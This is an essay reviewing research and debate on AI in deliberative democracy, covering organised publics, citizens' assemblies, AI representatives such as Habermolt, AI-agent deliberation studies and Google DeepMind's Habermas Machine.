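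The second example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, about 500 childcare centres, and groups based in churches, rural areas and colleges. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion. ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, its Black barbershops and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The leaders, who had spent years negotiating with each other about smaller things, kept the coalition together. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

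Much of this account comes from ISAIAH's former executive director, and nobody can know whether the laws would have passed without the group. The account also shows that organised publics still face a limit on how many people can join one discussion. ISAIAH's organisers meet for four hours every other Monday, about 100 hours a year, and a smaller leadership team meets for three hours a month. A few people deliberate for many, as in an assembly, but these leaders have to go back to members who know them and can stop following them.

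Farrell and Han concede that they overstate their differences with deliberative democrats, and that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition, though not replace it. Ireland's abortion referendum is an example, since rival campaigns fought over what the assembly had recommended. They also admit that organised publics can be dangerous, as when civic associations helped the Nazis in Weimar Germany. They think longer assemblies would work better than short ones because the members would develop loyalties, and Landemore has come to a similar view with her idea of civic love. The remaining objection is that 100 people in Connecticut can become loyal to each other without anybody else in the state feeling bound by what they decide.

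### Who owns the discussion?

Farrell develops the point about power in a companion essay, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who compared a representative sample to a map. A map gives information about a country, but nobody has authorised it to act for the country and nobody can hold it to account. Farrell thinks this is why mini-publics appeal to AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI offered to fund experiments in deciding democratically how its models should behave, for example when users ask them to criticise public figures. The results were not binding, and the questions did not include when to release a model or who should get the profits.

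Landemore advised that programme. Alvaro Oleart and Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025), two critics of mini-publics, cite her role as a sign that deliberative democrats have grown too close to technology companies. But they also quote a 2024 interview in which she called the companies "a huge part of the problem" and said that their incentives were completely misaligned with the common good. She evidently still thought that advising them was worthwhile. Allen's network also has ties to technology companies. Microsoft helped fund the roadmap research, and the network's members include employees of Microsoft and Meta. Allen and her colleagues still asked the government to license AI laboratories.

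Oleart and Palomo Hernández mainly object that mini-publics bypass unions, parties and movements by inviting people to take part as individuals. Using AI to multiply these assemblies would add participants but barely change how the assemblies relate to the rest of politics. It would also give technology companies control of another part of public life. The same objection applies to the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's experimental AI mediator, which drafts statements that a group might agree on.

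They base part of their case on European Commission panels. For a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, organisers gave members goggles to meet as avatars in a simulated Commission. The goggles added obstacles for older members, and the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. The panel then recommended close cooperation with the private sector. At another panel, organisers used an image generator to create portraits of people the policy was meant to help. Several showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

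The portraits are a strong example of software replacing people the organisers could have recruited. The business-friendly recommendations are weaker evidence, because members might have reached them in any format. The two parts of the complaint need different remedies. Publicly owned AI would help if the problem is corporate ownership, and the Allen Lab has published a primer on how to build it. But public ownership would not stop assemblies from bypassing organised groups.

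### Do governments lack information or a reason to act?

All these critics believe that telling a government what people think is not enough. The political scientist Daniel Berliner gives a reason to agree, arguing that governments often fail to respond to the public for reasons other than a lack of information. A better summary of voters' views will not help if a minister already knows what they want and loses nothing by refusing it.

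France offers a rough test. The government dropped its planned fuel tax rise in December 2018, after weeks of protest and before the Great National Debate began. Dobler found no effect from the contributions to the debate itself. This supports Berliner, but not every part of the critics' case. The Yellow Vests had no recognised leaders or lasting organisation, so an unorganised crowd can sometimes force a government to back down. Information mattered too, since the official analysis of the contributions was unreliable.

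David Riveros Garcia, a researcher at Allen's lab, built software to fight corruption in Paraguay. The Ash Center reports that he concluded transparency alone is not enough, and that the design of such tools must include power and collective action.

Some governments want to respond but can't. Weinberg argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. A town council with three staff members and 10,000 comments has this problem. Pressure from a movement won't solve it, but software or the training that InnovateUS offers might. Berliner's argument therefore counts against AI tools mainly where officials don't want to act.

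Legislators can make consultation harder to abandon. A new California law aims to make the state's deliberation programme, Engaged California, last, according to the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI*. But even a permanent programme can produce recommendations that nobody follows.

### Could AI make organising cheaper?

If power comes from organising, AI might matter most outside the assemblies. In *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025), Tiago Peixoto, who works on digital government at the World Bank, suggests that AI may change the basic economics of collective action as well as the scale of deliberation. Organising takes time and money, and people are tempted to leave the work to others because they benefit either way. Suppose a landlord wants to demolish a block of flats. The tenants have to find each other, talk across several languages, understand a long planning application and write an objection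 before the deadline. A language model could do much of the translating, explaining and drafting in an afternoon.

This is a promising reply to Farrell and Han, but it addresses only some of the effort that participation takes. ISAIAH survived 2022 because its leaders had spent hundreds of hours learning to trust each other, and software can't do that for them. Politicians also learn from the effort people make. A politician who sees 500 people at a meeting knows they may turn up to vote, but she learns very little from 500 letters that took a few seconds each. Farrell and Han worry that campaigns will use AI to send each voter a tailored appeal instead of building a coalition. Such a campaign might win an election with supporters who have nothing in common and would split over their first disagreement.

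Cheaper organising would help the landlord as well. Allen told Gultasli that AI will make everyone better able to organise, including movements for democracy, and that it will shift the balance towards populists only if they alone use it. The tenants would probably gain more than the landlord, who could already afford a lawyer, as long as they can use models about as good as his.

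## What is lost when citizens let AI deliberate for them?

A tenant who asks a language model to draft an objection still decides whether to send it. An AI representative, a model trained to predict one person's views and to speak, negotiate or vote in that person's place, could make that decision for her. If it worked, everyone could take part in every decision without having to find the time.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) examine what would be lost if citizens let AI deliberate for them. They reviewed the experiments that followed the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and found researchers using language models in four ways: to summarise what people say, to aggregate opinions into statements many can support, to represent people, and to facilitate their discussions.

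They test each use against six things that make democracy valuable. Equality means every citizen has an equal say over how the state uses its power. Authorisation means officials get their power from citizens, who can hold them to account. Participation matters because taking part in politics develops civic virtue, which some philosophers consider part of a good life. Conciliation lets people with opposed interests live together, and depends on the losers having a reason to accept defeat. Transformation happens when people change their minds by engaging with those who disagree. Collective intelligence means pooling what citizens know, which can lead to better decisions.

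| Use of AI | What it could add | Values most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Officials can take in thousands of comments | All six, if the summary is wrong or slanted |
| Aggregating | Compromises that nobody had proposed | Conciliation |
| Representing | A say for people who have no time | Participation, conciliation, transformation, collective intelligence |
| Facilitating | Cheaper online discussion | Conciliation and transformation, if it replaces meeting in person |

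They worry least about facilitation, though they doubt it will achieve much. They think that the main obstacle to mass deliberation is that most people don't want to spend hours on it, and that Landemore's AI facilitators would not change this.

### When an AI representative votes correctly

Suppose Ana's town is deciding whether to close its library. She works late, so her AI representative joins an online debate with her neighbours' representatives and votes to keep the library open, which is how she would have voted.

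If a citizen lets AI deliberate for her about funding a library, her preference still counts as much as anyone else's. But she has persuaded nobody, because she never told her neighbours that her son does his homework there, and she has heard nobody, including the man whose home care the council might cut to pay for the library. She has also had no practice at arguing with people she will have to go on living beside. Lazar and Manuali conclude that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine.

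Even if the representatives predicted everyone's views perfectly, their vote would only be a very good opinion poll. It would reflect what Ana thinks now, but the 32-country Deliberative Polls suggested that she might think something else after a discussion.

Citizens already delegate politics to elected representatives, who often represent them badly. Lazar and Manuali accept that an AI representative might be more faithful and think the experiment is worth running. Ana was not going to attend the debate anyway, so she lost no practice at deliberating by sending software. The objection is much stronger if the AI replaces a meeting she would have attended, or if the council stops holding meetings because AI representatives are cheaper.

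Lazar and Manuali also doubt that a crowd of AI representatives would be as wise as a crowd of people. They cite the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows how a large group can be more reliable than its members. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will choose it about 99.9% of the time. If 1,001 equally accurate AI representatives all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 55% of the time. Neither extreme is realistic, since people copy each other's mistakes too, but the majority's accuracy depends heavily on how much the representatives differ.

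### AI representatives in practice

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI representatives already deliberate with each other. Each representative interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks through the open debates at intervals she chooses and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It then writes an opinion in her name and ranks the statements that other representatives have proposed. She can correct any of this later, and a weekly email shows her the action most likely to have misrepresented her.

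Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion in their representative's notes. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the notes, but users who never read them cannot know whether they should be. When a user does make a correction, it affects only the representative's future contributions.

The opinions were also suspiciously alike. Opinions that representatives wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 when the representative first interviewed its user about the topic. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more definite views. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that a model produces its own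 default opinion when it has too little information about its user's, in which case Ana's vote would partly reflect the model's opinion.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports similar results for models that deliberate without representing anyone. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents answered a survey on a topic from a real citizens' assembly, and in two thirds of the runs they also discussed the topic. Their discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, almost the same as the human score of 2.98. But the agents began with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human assemblies.

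Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether a group's reasoning is consistent. For each pair of participants, the index calculates one correlation between their views on the relevant considerations and another between their policy rankings. The group's score is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. If a pair's correlations are 0.8 for considerations and 0.2 for policies, the gap is 0.6 and the pair scores −0.2. If both correlations are 0.2, the pair scores 1. A group can therefore score well while disagreeing, as long as its members disagree about policies to the same extent as they disagree about the considerations.

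Discussion raised this score by 0.099 in human assemblies, but by only 0.029 among AI agents with detailed instructions to deliberate well. On some contested topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform, the agents' score fell.

This is partly due to the design. Most groups consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions and randomness set to zero, so they were bound to sound alike. Mixing models from different companies raised diversity, but only to about half the human level. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints taken from real assembly members, which raised their diversity above the human level without improving their reasoning. The models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that a polite, well-argued discussion between AI agents is poor evidence that they are learning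 from each other.

### What better models could fix

Lazar and Manuali surveyed the research in mid-2024, and several of their objections concern errors that models may stop making. They cite models inventing content, missing rare but important points, and subtly changing the meaning of comments sent to a US government agency. They also thought models could not yet reliably predict a voter's judgements.

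Models have improved a great deal since then, but 2025 research by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*, found that AI summaries systematically under-represent minorities and change with the order in which the model reads the comments. Human officials make such mistakes too, but Lazar and Manuali think software should meet a higher standard because nobody can hold a model to account and one model's bias can affect every consultation that uses it.

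Even a perfect model would leave Ana without any practice at politics and give her little reason to accept defeat. If the town votes by a show of hands and she loses, she can count the hands. If a model produces the result from everyone's opinions, she can't inspect how it got there, and a second run might produce a different result. She also can't rule out tampering, which people with a lot at stake would have good reason to try. Lazar and Manuali think a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with protections for minorities meets this standard, but they doubt a language model ever will.

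This objection applies much less to a model that drafts proposals than to one that makes the decision. If a model writes five compromises and the town votes on them, the losers can still count the votes, but they can't see why those five compromises reached the ballot.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, divides the work roughly this way. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group sees. The members then rank those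 drafts themselves, criticize the winning draft in writing, and rank a revised set.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each act as mediator. These mediators had training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

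Agreement within the groups also increased. The gap between the majority and minority shares grew by about eight percentage points on average, which would turn a 60–40 split into 64–36. Agreement did not change in a comparison group whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

The machine gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Where members disagreed, the smaller side averaged 29% of the group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, this rose to 0.36. So designers can reduce the problem that Zhu and colleagues found in summaries. Members' own views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

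The researchers then recruited 200 people who mirrored the UK population for a virtual citizens' assembly, with three weekly one-hour sessions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change. The members heard no experts, so these shifts came only from the opinions and the machine's statements.

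### Is this deliberation without citizens?

The participants never spoke to each other, and critics have called the process "deliberation without citizens". Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that isolated exchanges with a machine are not deliberation. He thinks people come to understand each other's values through the friction that the machine removes. He also notes that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

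Another critic, Volpe, objects to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition of good discussion, not its goal. Flechtner adds that people may rate a statement highly either because they have reasoned their way to it or because its wording bothers nobody, and the ratings don't show which.

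Habermolt gives some support to the worry about wording. Its representatives also vote on shared statements, and two AI judges rated how easily a government could act on the winning ones. Their average scores were 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, where 1 means a pure statement of principle. Ana and a neighbour who wants to close the library could both endorse a statement as general as "the town should spend its money wisely".

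The designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), concede in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing from AI-mediated deliberation, and that large groups might produce bland statements. But they argue that people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. Most participants in the experiments felt they had influenced the outcome, and many said they had learned about other viewpoints. The designers also say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, and that the machine should not make binding policy by itself.

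The machine's designers suggest a way to include more people without hiding the process. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. The designers would also like to show residents the rankings the machine predicts for them, so that residents can correct mistakes. This would partly meet Lazar and Manuali's demand for a procedure that losers can inspect, but experience with Habermolt suggests that few people would check.

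The 2024 experiments can't settle the argument, because none compared the machine with a group that talked. They show only that it brings people closer together than reading strangers' paragraphs does. "Without citizens" is an exaggeration, since people wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and chose the winner. But they never had to answer one another, so the process is closer to a very good consultation than to deliberation.

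### Who controls the mediator?

Participants in the experiments found the machine's statements less biased than those written by people. Sætra worries that this appearance of neutrality will make people less critical of what they read. Enríquez and colleagues give a reason to share his concern. They cite studies in which AI-written messages shifted policy views as effectively as human-written ones, and conversations with AI changed voters' preferences.

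The Habermas Machine's designers checked whether slanted statements explained the changes of opinion in their assembly and found no evidence that they did. This is reassuring about accidental bias, but it offers little assurance against a government or company that wanted a particular result. Such a sponsor could leave the voting rule alone and adjust which drafts people vote on. Lafont's objection to blind deference would then apply to the participants as well as to citizens outside the assembly.

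Distrust of AI could discourage people from taking part even if the mediator is fair. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not tried a working system, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, AI will bring back the self-selection that sortition is supposed to prevent.

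### Where the two sides agree

Hardly anyone in this debate wants AI to do all the deliberating. Landemore said in 2026 that people cannot outsource deliberation entirely. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help citizens find information, express themselves and understand one another. They prefer software that finds agreement among positions people have written over software that writes the agreement itself, as the Habermas Machine does. Flechtner would use models to translate, summarize and prompt people to reflect, but would leave people to judge which reasons are good.

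Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but they think models could strengthen the informal public sphere, Habermas's second track. A model could translate and explain official documents, or reorder a social media feed so that it stops rewarding outrage. They even welcome some of the AI-assisted forums they reviewed, as long as nobody uses them to settle a dispute.

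Their boundary is sensible, but the informal uses can still do harm. A company whose model decides which complaints millions of people see has a lot of influence over parliament's agenda, and nobody votes on how it uses that influence.

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, offers a more practical test in its work on "deliberative muscles", asking whether a tool leaves people more capable once it is gone. Ana's representative would fail if it only voted for her. It might pass if it also asked her about the library, showed her the best case for closing it, and told her when the next meeting was. On Habermolt, interviewing users about the topic also made their opinions less alike, so a representative that asks Ana more questions may represent her better, though it would take up some of the time it was supposed to save her.
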